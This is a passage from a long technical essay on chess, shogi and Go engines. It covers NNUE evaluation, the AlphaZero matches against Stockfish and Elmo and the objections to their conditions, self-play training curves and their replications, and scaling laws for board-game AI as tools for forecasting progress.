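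The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) tested the programmers' belief more fairly than a single match arranged by DeepMind. The championship began in 2010, and each season ends with a 100-game match between the two best engines. Leela beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the May 2019 final and won the title again in spring 2020. An engine with AlphaGo's kind of search had become at least as strong as the best hand-written one, which refuted Rosenthal's prediction that such a search would never suit chess. However, the 2019 margin was worth only about 24 Elo points. It also depended on the hardware, because Leela needs graphics cards while Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, and there is no neutral way to decide how much of each makes a fair match.

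In July 2020 Stockfish beat Leela, also by 53.5 to 46.5. Stockfish still had a hand-written evaluation function, so the programmers who had expected steady testing to keep producing gains were right about that. A few weeks later, Stockfish's developers added a neural network.

### A network fast enough for alpha-beta

That network was an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" with its initials reversed. Yu Nasu invented the design in 2018 for shogi programs. It replaces the evaluation function in an alpha-beta engine that runs on an ordinary processor, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *NNUE* explains. Its inputs developed from an older idea in the shogi program Bonanza, which assigned each piece a value based on its square and where the king stood.

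An NNUE saves time by reusing earlier calculations. Neighboring positions in an alpha-beta search mostly differ by one move, so nearly everything the network calculated for one position is still valid for the next. Näf's *NNUE* describes the two parts that make this possible, an encoding called HalfKP and a set of running totals called the accumulator.

HalfKP describes the board with yes-or-no inputs, each standing for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and there is a white knight on f3". The king and the other piece can each be on any of 64 squares, and the other piece can be any of ten kinds (five types in two colors), which gives 40,960 combinations. The network has one set of these inputs from White's point of view and one from Black's. At most 30 inputs in each set are on at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

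In Stockfish's first version, every input had a list of 256 weights. The first layer of the network simply adds up the lists for the inputs that are on, which gives 256 totals for each side. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input switches off and another switches on, so the new totals a′ follow from the old totals a:

a′ = a − w(knight on g1) + w(knight on f3)

That takes 512 additions and subtractions for each side's totals, compared with 7,680 additions to calculate them from scratch with 30 pieces on the board. A capture also removes the list for the captured piece. A king move takes more work because it changes every input in that king's own set, so the program has to add up that side's totals again. When the search takes a move back, it can reuse totals it has already stored.

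The layers after the first are tiny. They turn the 512 totals into 32 numbers, those into another 32, and those into a single evaluation, with about 17,000 multiplications in all. The network uses small whole numbers, so a processor can multiply many of them at once. A graphics card would help little here because it works best on large batches of positions, while alpha-beta usually needs one result before it can decide which position to examine next.

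Engine authors already used this kind of shortcut elsewhere. FUSc# updated its record of the occupied squares after each move instead of rebuilding it. In the May 2017 thread, lucasart had suggested using a network for pawn structure alone, because pawns move so rarely that an engine could store the results and reuse them. Daniel José, who wrote the engine Andscacs, objected that judging pawns well also requires looking at the other pieces. Nasu's design avoids this problem by reusing the calculation for every piece.

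With its new network, Stockfish examined fewer positions per second but played much better. This settled the argument about speed under the conditions the skeptics had in mind, an ordinary processor and an alpha-beta search. Stockfish won every TCEC season from then through 2024, and a 2024 release removed the hand-written evaluation completely.

### Network evaluation and alpha-beta search

The programmers of 2017 believed that hand-written evaluation would remain better than a network and that alpha-beta search suited chess. They were wrong about evaluation, and within three years Stockfish, the strongest hand-written engine, had adopted a network. Stockfish kept alpha-beta search and, with its network, was stronger than Leela, which supported their second belief. But alpha-beta's advantage was smaller than many of them had thought, since Leela had twice won the title without it. Stockfish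 also benefited from the rival method, because its later networks were trained partly on Leela's games.

Some programmers treated the two beliefs separately as soon as they saw AlphaZero. In the TalkChess thread *Google's AlphaGo team has been working on chess*, Shawul said he had expected DeepMind to use alpha-beta with its network. He added that a week before the announcement, a member called Remi had been asking why nobody was trying a network with MCTS. CheckersGuy, who had called networks too slow in May, now wondered whether DeepMind's network might do better with alpha-beta. Another member, hgm, thought programmers could eventually make such a network far simpler. One suggestion in the thread was to give a "vastly smaller" network ready-made information about features such as pawn structure and king safety. NNUE is vastly smaller than AlphaZero's network, but it needs only the positions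 of the pieces.

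## Judging AlphaZero's results against Stockfish and Elmo

In December 2017, chess websites reported that AlphaZero had taught itself chess in four hours and then beaten Stockfish without losing a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint, released before peer review, gives a slightly different account. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, for 700,000 steps, and measured its rating during training in evaluation games at one second a move. The table shows when each copy passed the program it was compared with. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the last column gives the chip-hours used by the 5,000 chips that generated the training games.

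| Game | Program passed | Training steps | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 300,000 | 4 | 20,000 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 | Under 2 | Under 10,000 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | 8 | 40,000 |

Training continued after these points, to a total of 9 hours in chess, 12 in shogi and 34 in Go, and the fully trained versions played the matches. Klein, in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, gave the training times as four hours for chess and two for shogi, and many people have since repeated the four-hour figure.

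### Why "four hours" misleads

The 5,000 chips were first-generation TPUs, and 64 newer TPUs updated the network. One first-generation chip would have needed more than two years to do 20,000 chip-hours of work, and the four in the machine AlphaZero used for its matches would have needed about seven months. Assuming a steady rate of play, AlphaZero played about 19 million games against itself before it passed Stockfish.

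In a statement to Doggers quoted in *AlphaZero Chess*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" for this reason. The figure also leaves out the time the team spent designing and testing the method.

The number of hours also depends on how a team arranges the training. *Science* published the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in December 2018. It reports that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours instead of the eight reported earlier, although it needed only 74,000 steps instead of 165,000. The team had used 16 chips to update the network instead of 64. The number of chips generating games was still 5,000, so 30 hours comes to 150,000 chip-hours, almost four times the earlier figure.

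So the four hours of training is a poor measure of how much work it took to learn chess. It still matters to forecasters who hope for some warning, because a company with enough chips could go from random play to the best chess program in the world in an afternoon.

### The first matches

Each match in the preprint had 100 games, at one minute a move. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

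| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 60% | 70 |

The last column comes from turning the Elo formula round. If s is the score as a fraction, the lead is

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

For chess, 0.64/0.36 is 1.78, and its logarithm is 0.25, which gives a lead of 100 points. With 100 games, the 95 percent confidence interval is fairly wide, from 67 to 135 points.

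Most of AlphaZero's rating lead over Stockfish came from its games with White. It won 25 of those and drew 25, a lead of 191 Elo points. With Black it won 3 and drew 47, a lead of only 21 points. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Klein he was fairly sure that not even God could win three out of four White games against Stockfish without some kind of handicap. AlphaZero won only half of its White games, and its 75 percent score in them included half a point for each draw.

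### The objections

The objections were mostly about how DeepMind had set up Stockfish. Nakamura called the match "dishonest", though he did not think fairer conditions would have changed the winner. Romstad said the result was not very meaningful, and that the percentage of draws would have been much higher with more normal settings.

AlphaZero played Stockfish 8, which was a year old. Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on each move, and Romstad pointed out that its developers had put a lot of effort into making it identify critical positions and spend more time on them. It also had no opening book, the stored list of good first moves that engines normally use in competition. Larry Kaufman, who advised the developers of the rival engine Komodo, thought AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training.

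The most technical argument was about Stockfish's hash table, for which DeepMind allotted one gigabyte of memory. An engine uses this table to store positions it has examined, so that it need not examine them again when a different order of moves leads to them. BB+, in *Alpha Zero*, a December 2017 thread on the Open Chess forum, calculated that one gigabyte holds about 128 million positions. Stockfish was examining 70 million a second, so even if it stored only a tenth of them, the table would be full after a third of the minute it had for each move.

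H.G. Muller replied in the thread that this was a "pathetic excuse". In his experience, doubling the table added only 5 to 8 Elo points, and nothing once the table was large enough. He estimated that storing every position from a one-minute search would take 42 gigabytes, but that a tenth of that was enough in practice because so many positions recur. Going from one gigabyte to 4.2 is about two doublings, or 10 to 16 points. Mark Lefler thought the loss was nearer 50, partly because Stockfish's 64 parallel searches share their results through the table. He attributed about 40 more points to the outdated version, and thought the missing book could account for the rest of AlphaZero's lead. Muller and Lefler agreed that someone should measure these effects, which nobody in the thread had done.

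Some critics also thought the hardware was unfair to Stockfish. Nakamura said AlphaZero was using "the Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was probably thinking of the 5,000 chips used in training, because AlphaZero used only four in the match. Stockfish ran 64 searches at once, on a machine more powerful than a laptop. BB+ made a better argument, guessing that AlphaZero's four chips could do at least 100 times as many operations a second as Stockfish's processors, and that this was worth at least 200 Elo points. Muller answered that the two kinds of chip were different. Stockfish would hardly run on AlphaZero's chips, so he saw no sense in saying that it had been denied them.

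The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) criticized the evidence because DeepMind had not released the program and the ten chess games it published were all wins for AlphaZero.

### The rematch

DeepMind played new matches in early 2018 and reported them in the *Science* paper. The conditions followed those of the 2016 TCEC final, which Stockfish had won. DeepMind also gave Stockfish endgame tables, which list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) gives the size of the hash table.

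| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero won again, but its lead was about half as large. The margin of error on the second lead is only about 8 points either way, so the difference is too large to be luck. Romstad correctly predicted more draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent of games. It is hard to say how much of the change came from giving Stockfish fairer conditions, because both programs also had more time, and strong engines tend to draw more often when they have longer.

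Further matches addressed particular objections. Pete reports that AlphaZero got virtually the same result against the newest development version of Stockfish, from 13 January 2018, as against Stockfish 8. Lefler had expected a newer version to be about 40 points stronger, which would have removed most of a 52-point lead. In the TalkChess thread *Alphazero news* (2018), a member called OneTrickPony suggested a possible reason. Developers measure an engine's progress against similar engines, and a 50-point gain measured that way may not amount to 50 points against a very different opponent. The same doubt applied to AlphaGo's self-play ratings.

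AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, but lost noticeably more games with Black. A program with a fixed book tends to repeat itself, so DeepMind had AlphaZero choose its early moves partly at random to avoid duplicate games, and the *Science* paper says this also caused some of the losses. In a post quoted in *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), Matthew Lai, by then on the AlphaZero team, said that critics would have found a bad line in any book, so the team used one that Stockfish itself had generated.

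BB+ had also objected that the preprint's tests used common human openings that AlphaZero had often played in training. The *Science* paper adds a match with 100 games from each of the 50 openings that TCEC chose for its 2016 final. AlphaZero won that match too, though both sides lost more games because many of the openings favor one player.

### The objections that survive

The rematch addressed the complaints about the time control, Stockfish's memory and version, and the opening book. It only partly addressed the complaint about hardware, through games in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish's full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, but Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth.

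Giving a program a tenth of the time has much the same effect as running it on a chip a tenth as fast. A tenfold hardware advantage therefore can't explain AlphaZero's win, but the hundredfold advantage that BB+ suspected could. Stockfish would probably have won a fair match, if fair means that both programs run the same number of operations a second.

Other definitions of fairness favor AlphaZero. BB+ himself estimated that the four TPUs used about 300 watts, roughly what he guessed Stockfish's machine used. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, a blog post that accompanied the *Science* paper, likens the speed of one TPU to that of a Titan V graphics card, and ChessBase noted that a $1,200 card performed almost as well. Training AlphaZero required a data center, but hardware equivalent to the four TPUs it played on cost only a few thousand dollars.

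The objection about independent testing still fully applies. In *Alphazero news*, Daniel Shawul asked DeepMind to release the program and its networks because many people would not be satisfied with in-house tests. Lai replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's systems, and that the published method was detailed enough for others to copy. DeepMind did release 210 games this time, including defeats. A member posted one in *Alphazero news* that AlphaZero lost to Stockfish in 22 moves. But DeepMind released no games from the match against the opening book, the match several critics most wanted to see.

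The best independent evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, which followed the published method and beat Stockfish in the 2019 TCEC final. That result showed the method could match the best engines under rules DeepMind had not set, but it could not confirm AlphaZero's 52-point Elo lead over Stockfish.

### A thousand times fewer positions

The preprint gave chess search speeds of 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish, but the *Science* paper put them at 60,000 and 60 million. Someone in *Alphazero news* asked whether DeepMind had slowed AlphaZero down. Lai said he believed the first figures came from the starting position alone, while the later ones were averages over whole games. By either set of figures, Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second. In the games where AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's time and still won, it examined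 about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

Silver and colleagues suggest another reason, besides the network's choice of moves, why AlphaZero needed to search so few positions. MCTS may handle a network's mistakes better than alpha-beta search does. Suppose a search ends at 100 positions that are all even, but the network misjudges one as a certain win, worth +1. Averaging gives the group a value of 0.01, while taking the highest value gives it +1 and leads the search to favor the misjudged position.

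Later events count against this explanation as a general rule. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to its alpha-beta search in 2020, and the engine became stronger than Leela.

### Elmo and the shogi programmers

Elmo had won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2017. Like Stockfish, it used alpha-beta search, and in the preprint match it had the same limits of one gigabyte of memory and one minute per move. DeepMind also switched off Elmo's entering-king rule, which lets a player whose king has reached the far side of the board win on a count of pieces. Computer tournaments use this rule because a king in that position is very hard to checkmate.

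Shogi programmers complained about the conditions in much the same way as chess programmers, according to a poster in the TalkChess thread *The Stockfish of shogi* (2020). This brief recollection on a chess forum is weak evidence of how widely they shared that view. AlphaZero's lead was also larger in shogi. Even if better settings had been worth the full 100 points that Stockfish's defenders were arguing over, AlphaZero would still have led Elmo by 300.

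The rematch supports this. With three hours a game, AlphaZero won 91.2 percent of its games against Elmo, again a lead of about 400 rating points, with no sign of the drop seen in chess. It also won at the faster pace used in the championship, and against a second strong program, Aperyqhapaq. With one hundredth of Elmo's time, it still won 46 percent of the games. The hardware argument is therefore much weaker in shogi, because AlphaZero could have given up a hundredfold advantage and remained about level.

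AlphaZero's shogi games puzzled people who knew the game. One TalkChess member who went through the games selected by the champion Yoshiharu Habu called them "utterly impenetrable". AlphaZero did not follow the standard openings or the usual principles of king safety, and it sometimes moved its king to the middle of the board before retreating and winning.

By 2020, participants in *The Stockfish of shogi* were arguing about whether newer programs had caught up with AlphaZero. One thought a leading combination of the day was "no AlphaZero", and another replied that if it did as well on much weaker hardware, it was the stronger of the two. They could not settle the question because they had no copy of AlphaZero to play against. Other developers did succeed with AlphaZero's method, however, and dlshogi, which combines a deep network with MCTS, won the world championship in 2022 and 2023.

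### Whether AlphaZero broke the trend in chess

Some experts said straight away that the result was foreseeable. Garry Kasparov told Klein that AlphaZero was a remarkable achievement "even if we should have expected it after AlphaGo", and Kaufman said that after AlphaGo Zero he had been "rather expecting something like this". But neither had published a forecast, and Kasparov said in the same interview that people had always assumed chess required too much empirical knowledge for a machine to learn it from scratch. Ratings are a better test of how surprising the result was than these remarks.

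AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) looked for jumps in the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia without checking them. It assumed a straight-line trend and found no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years, though another AI Impacts page dates a jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five. Part of the 2008 jump came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer that year. A much stronger engine, Rybka 3, also took the lead in 2008.

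The data behind this finding do not include AlphaZero, so they cannot show whether it broke the trend, though the finding is sometimes taken to mean that it did not. The association could not test AlphaZero because DeepMind had not released it and it did not run on the association's standard computers.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on a university blog that chess ratings had risen in a "remarkably linear" way for more than 30 years, although computing power had grown exponentially. In January 2018, some readers objected that AlphaZero, which was missing from his graph, overturned the argument. Others said that steady growth in Elo represented exponential growth in quality.

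Felten answered both in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that one could replace each rating R with something like 10^(R/400), which predicts results equally well. On that scale, the historical gain of about 50 points a year becomes growth of 33 percent a year. He preferred Elo because chess federations had chosen it to classify human players long before anyone was arguing about AI. The choice doesn't matter for judging a jump, though, because a lead of 100 points equals two years of progress on either scale.

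Felten rated AlphaZero at around 3,500, Stockfish at around 3,400, and perfect play at about 3,600, following research by Ken Regan. To see why ratings have a ceiling, suppose a player makes a mistake on one move in a hundred, and a game lasts 50 moves for each side. The player then gets through about half of all games without an error. Even a perfect opponent can only draw those games, so the player scores at least 25 percent and can't be more than about 200 points below perfection. Felten concluded that progress could continue for only a couple of years before leveling off. It had not leveled off by the summer of 2020, when Stockfish made a large gain by adding its network.

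By his figures, AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish equals about two years of progress, and its 52-point lead in the rematch equals one. Both fall far short of the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for.

But chess ratings could hardly have shown a big jump, because so many games were drawn. If AlphaZero had won all 161 games that were not drawn, its lead would have been 56 points instead of 52. *truth from zero* (2017), an analysis of engine ratings published soon after the preprint, shows that figures such as 3,500 are uncertain, because TCEC rated the latest Stockfish at 3,226 while another list rated a version of it above 3,400.

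Shogi has few draws, and AlphaZero's lead over Elmo was 400 points. At the chess engines' rate of 50 to 80 points a year, that would be five to eight years of progress. The comparison is crude because shogi engines may well have been improving faster than chess engines.

AlphaZero's result looks very different when compared with earlier programs that learned to evaluate chess positions for themselves. Lai's Giraffe was almost 1,000 rating points below the Stockfish of its time, and two years later AlphaZero was above a newer Stockfish. A gain of over 1,000 points would take more than 12 years at 80 points a year, or more than 20 years at 50. But Giraffe was one student's project, so much of the gain reflects a large company taking up the problem.

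## Reading self-play training curves for predictability

DeepMind saved copies of AlphaZero's network throughout training and rated them, so the team had a curve of its progress in chess, which seemed like a sudden jump to outsiders. Such a curve is useful to a forecaster if it is smooth enough to extend, a second run gives much the same curve, and somebody can estimate how high it will go before any full run. A curve can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

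### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero's cycle of self-play and training consists of three processes that run side by side, which Silver and colleagues describe in the AlphaGo Zero paper:

1. **Self-play.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. For the first 30 moves it picks moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them. After that it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes 25 percent random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move has some chance of a try.
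2. **Training.** The program draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are.
3. **Testing.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays a 400-game match against the best one and replaces it if it scores above 55 percent.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

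As before, v is the network's forecast, z is the result, and p and π are the move probabilities from the network and the search. The last term penalizes large weights θ, with c = 0.0001.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.2 and move B 0.8, but the search uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on A. Then π is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the second term is 1.26. If the network had also given A 0.75 and B 0.25, the term would have been 0.56, its lowest possible value here. If the network also forecast +0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. Training changes the weights to raise A's probability and lower the forecast. The next search in a similar position then starts with a higher probability for A and can use its simulations to look for an even better move.

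Search adds a great deal to the network's strength. The finished AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without search.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that performance improves "by a small amount" in each iteration. A replacement that scores the minimum 55 percent gains 35 Elo points, so a hundred of them add up to 3,500 points, although self-play gains like these tend to be inflated.

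### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

DeepMind published training curves for two runs, the second of which used a larger network. A residual block is a pair of network layers with a shortcut around them.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Program passed | AlphaGo Lee, after 36 hours | AlphaGo Master |
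| Match at the end | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Lee had taken several months to train. In the 100-game match, played under the time limits of the Seoul match, it ran on 48 of Google's TPU chips and AlphaGo Zero ran on four. A player with a 600-point lead would win 100 games in a row only about 4 percent of the time, so AlphaGo Zero's lead was probably larger than that.

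Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. They also call it surprising that it passed AlphaGo Lee so soon. They had reason to expect a strong program, because AlphaGo Master already used the same training method, search and network design. But Master started from human games and kept some hand-made inputs and quick playouts, and the developers did not foresee how fast training without human games would be.

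### The network trained on human games

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong players on the KGS server. This network played better than the self-taught one at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it, and the self-taught network ended up far ahead.

Someone comparing AlphaGo Zero with the network trained on human games after a few hours would have rightly concluded that human games gave the better start, but might have wrongly expected the advantage to last. The supply of human games was fixed. The KGS collection that DeepMind used for the first AlphaGo held 160,000 games. At a steady pace, AlphaGo Zero would have played about ten times as many in its first day, at a rising standard.

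Judging the networks by how well they predicted professional games would have made the mistake worse. The human-trained network remained better at predicting both professionals' moves and the winners of their games, even after it had become the weaker player. Move prediction was also misleading in Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. The program's agreement with professional moves stopped rising at about 46 percent after 125,000 training steps, but it kept getting stronger for roughly another million steps.

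### The open replications

Several teams rebuilt DeepMind's Go programs from the papers. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) built Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo. They kept close to AlphaZero's design but had to choose settings that DeepMind had not published, including the constant that controls how much the search explores and a penalty that stops parallel searches from all following the same line. With the penalty at a tenth of its normal value, the program won only 22 percent of games against the normal version.

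Leela Zero relied on volunteers' computers. David Wu built KataGo to try to reach the same strength with much less computing. The table uses figures from Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) to compare the three with AlphaZero's main Go run. TPUs and GPUs are different chips, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Program | Self-play hardware | Length | Total |
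|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | About 2 weeks | About 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | Several years | Not known |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

All three reached superhuman strength. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 players, including Shin Jinseo, who had no time limit. Tian and colleagues changed the code while training that version, so nobody can reproduce it exactly. They infer that the later, documented version is also superhuman because it matched the early one after about a million training steps and was about 150 points stronger at its best. They rate Minigo, another open program, as similar in strength to Leela Zero.

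KataGo beat ELF OpenGo in three 400-game matches, by margins of 69 to 96 Elo points, after training with about a fiftieth of the computation. One of Wu's changes balances two competing needs in training. Each game gives the network only one result for learning to predict the winner, so playing many quick games helps most with that. But the network's move probabilities improve only if the search is long enough to produce different ones. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a quarter of its turns, trains only on those, and uses a shorter search for the rest.

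Another change has the network predict which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the error shows up in that corner as well as in the game's result. To measure the effect of each change, Wu left them out one at a time in two-day runs. Without the predictions of ownership and score, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The factors for the six changes he tested multiply to about nine. He suspects this is an underestimate because several of the changes helped more as training went on, but some of the fiftyfold saving remains unexplained.

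A forecaster who assumed superhuman Go needed as much compute as AlphaZero or ELF OpenGo used would have been too high by a factor of 50 within about two years.

### Smoothness within a run

Tian and colleagues found that progress was much less smooth than DeepMind had reported. ELF OpenGo improved over the whole run, but its strength varied a good deal from one saved copy to the next, even against far weaker opponents. This variation continued late in training, when the weight updates were smaller. Their final version came from step 1.29 million of a 1.5-million-step run.

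Part of the disagreement is about how to rate the copies. Tian and colleagues found that the rating rose almost steadily when they compared each copy only with the one before, but declined between steps 300,000 and 400,000 when they rated each copy against a mixture of all the others. The first method also made the same run look better when they used a copy every 25,000 steps than when they used one every 50,000.

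The test that AlphaGo Zero's networks had to pass may explain some of the rest. It kept weaker networks from producing training games. ELF OpenGo and AlphaZero had no such test. But the test seems to slow training. When Tian and colleagues trained a small network for 12 hours by each method, the one trained AlphaZero's way won 100–0. They think this was mainly because AlphaZero's method keeps the hardware busier.

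ELF OpenGo's run also needed a correction early on. The network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon, and the games became too alike to learn much from. The program fixed this by training on equal numbers of wins for each color. Tian and colleagues thought the problem could otherwise have reinforced itself.

Small samples can also make a steady curve look uneven. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program trained on limited hardware and compares three late copies of it over 100 games each. With 400 searches a move, the ratings were 2,710, 2,714 and 2,658. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points either way, so the apparent drop at the end may be due to chance. A separate series of 28 measurements over nine hours rose by just 3 points between its first and second halves, so the program had probably stopped improving.

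A training curve can flatten before the method has reached its limit. In one of Wu's test runs, strength jumped when the program switched to a larger network. AlphaGo Zero's second run, also with a larger network, finished far stronger than AlphaGo Lee and also stronger than AlphaGo Master.

### Whether a second run gives the same curve

The replications confirmed DeepMind's main result, that a program can become superhuman at Go without human games, but they did not match its timetable. ELF OpenGo took nine days to become superhuman. Leela Zero lost time to bugs in the first 10 to 15 percent of its run, and at various points it trained on games from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, so its curve is not an independent replication. According to Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, KataGo's second long run took barely more than three days to pass the level its first had reached in a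 week. Wu had fixed some major bugs between the two runs.

These runs differed in hardware, settings and code, so they can't show how much of the variation is due to chance. To measure that, a team has to train the same program several times, changing only the random numbers. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) does this for chess and 9-by-9 Go, with five runs of each program. Every saved copy from every run plays every other, which puts all the runs on one Elo scale, and the results include the range between the best and worst run. This is a much better test of chance than comparing ELF OpenGo with AlphaZero. However, the smaller Go board makes it practical, and chance might matter more or less in a run a thousand times as long.

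Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero settings for chess, shogi and Go, changing only the amount of random noise to suit the number of legal moves. If the method had needed delicate adjustment for each game, it would probably have failed in at least one of them.

### Predicting large boards from small ones

Repeating a training run helps with prediction only after somebody has done it once. To predict the playing level beforehand, a forecaster needs experiments that use less compute and whose results carry over to the full run. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) tried this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

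Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The training took the equivalent of about 500 hours on one graphics card. He saved 2,800 copies of the networks and rated them in games against one another. Hex is well suited to this because a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones gave perfect play a rating of 0, so weaker play has a negative rating.

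For each amount of training computation, he took the best rating that any network had reached. Those best ratings start level with random play, rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation, and flatten out at perfect play. With b for the width of the board and C for the number of arithmetic operations in training, the fitted formulas are

rising part = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430b − 4,400

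random play = 570 − 270b

The predicted rating follows the rising part of the curve but never drops below random play or goes above 0, the rating of a perfect player. On the 9-by-9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a predicted rating of 7,650 − 3,870 − 4,400 = −620. Ten times as many operations raise it to −110, which increases the expected score against a perfect player from about 3 percent to 35 percent.

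Making the board one row wider costs 430 points, and making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times the computation. (Jones also writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each row. His formula gives 270, which fits better with the 2,000-point gap he reports for the 9-by-9 board.)

He then fitted the formula to results from small boards alone and used it to predict results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank quickly as he added more small boards. Before starting, he had wondered whether strength would show "spikes" where a network discovered some key idea. He found none, though he warns that this could be because the game's rules are so simple.

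Jones noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two thirds of the games (the fitted slope gives 71 percent). The same thing happens in a much simpler contest, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps training in Hex works like collecting strategies, and whoever has found the best one wins, but Jones treats the similarity as a possible coincidence.

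He also found that computation during play can replace computation during training. Each tenfold increase in training let him cut the search during games by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength, until no search remained. A forecast of a program's strength therefore also has to specify how much it searches during games.

Applying this to Go would have been harder. Full-board Go has no perfect player to set the top of the scale, and forecasting when a program will beat professionals requires knowing where professionals fall on that scale. Taking the best of many runs also hides the bad ones, and a company paying for a single large run has to worry about getting a bad one. Jones published more than three years after AlphaZero. His method requires an algorithm that already works on small boards, so it could not have helped forecasters in 2014, but a team with AlphaGo Zero's algorithm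 could have tried it.

### Power laws in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain why ratings rise in a straight line of this kind. They convert each rating R into a strength γ = 10^(R/400), the scale that Felten considered for chess, so that

expected score = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

If a rating rises by some number k for every tenfold increase in a quantity X, then γ is proportional to X^(k/400). That is a power law, the same kind of relation that researchers have found between the errors of language models and their size. The expected score then depends only on the ratio of the two players' resources:

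expected score = 1 / (1 + (X₂/X₁)^α), with α = k/400

Neumann and Gros tested this on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and twist a quarter of the board after each move. They trained small networks with AlphaZero's method and repeated every setting six times with different random numbers. This produced 1,326 trained programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

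| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength against training computation, at the best size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size against training computation | 0.62 | 0.63 |

A network with twice as many weights as its opponent should score 1/(1 + 0.5^0.88), or 65 percent. The trend held until the programs came close to perfect play. The relation with computation also held for the average of the six runs, so it does not depend on picking the luckiest run, whereas Jones's might.

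The last row follows from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with computation C, then the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The measured sizes fit this prediction well.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) concludes that such laws let a developer know in advance which network size will give the highest rating for a given training budget. This is true once somebody has measured the exponents for a game, but they do not carry over reliably to other games. Connect Four and Pentago are quite different games with almost the same exponents, but Jones's results for Hex imply an exponent of about 1.3 for computation instead of 0.55. Gaining 1,000 points takes about 90 times the computation at the Hex rate and about 35,000 times at the Connect Four rate. Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ. The reason may be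 the games themselves, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

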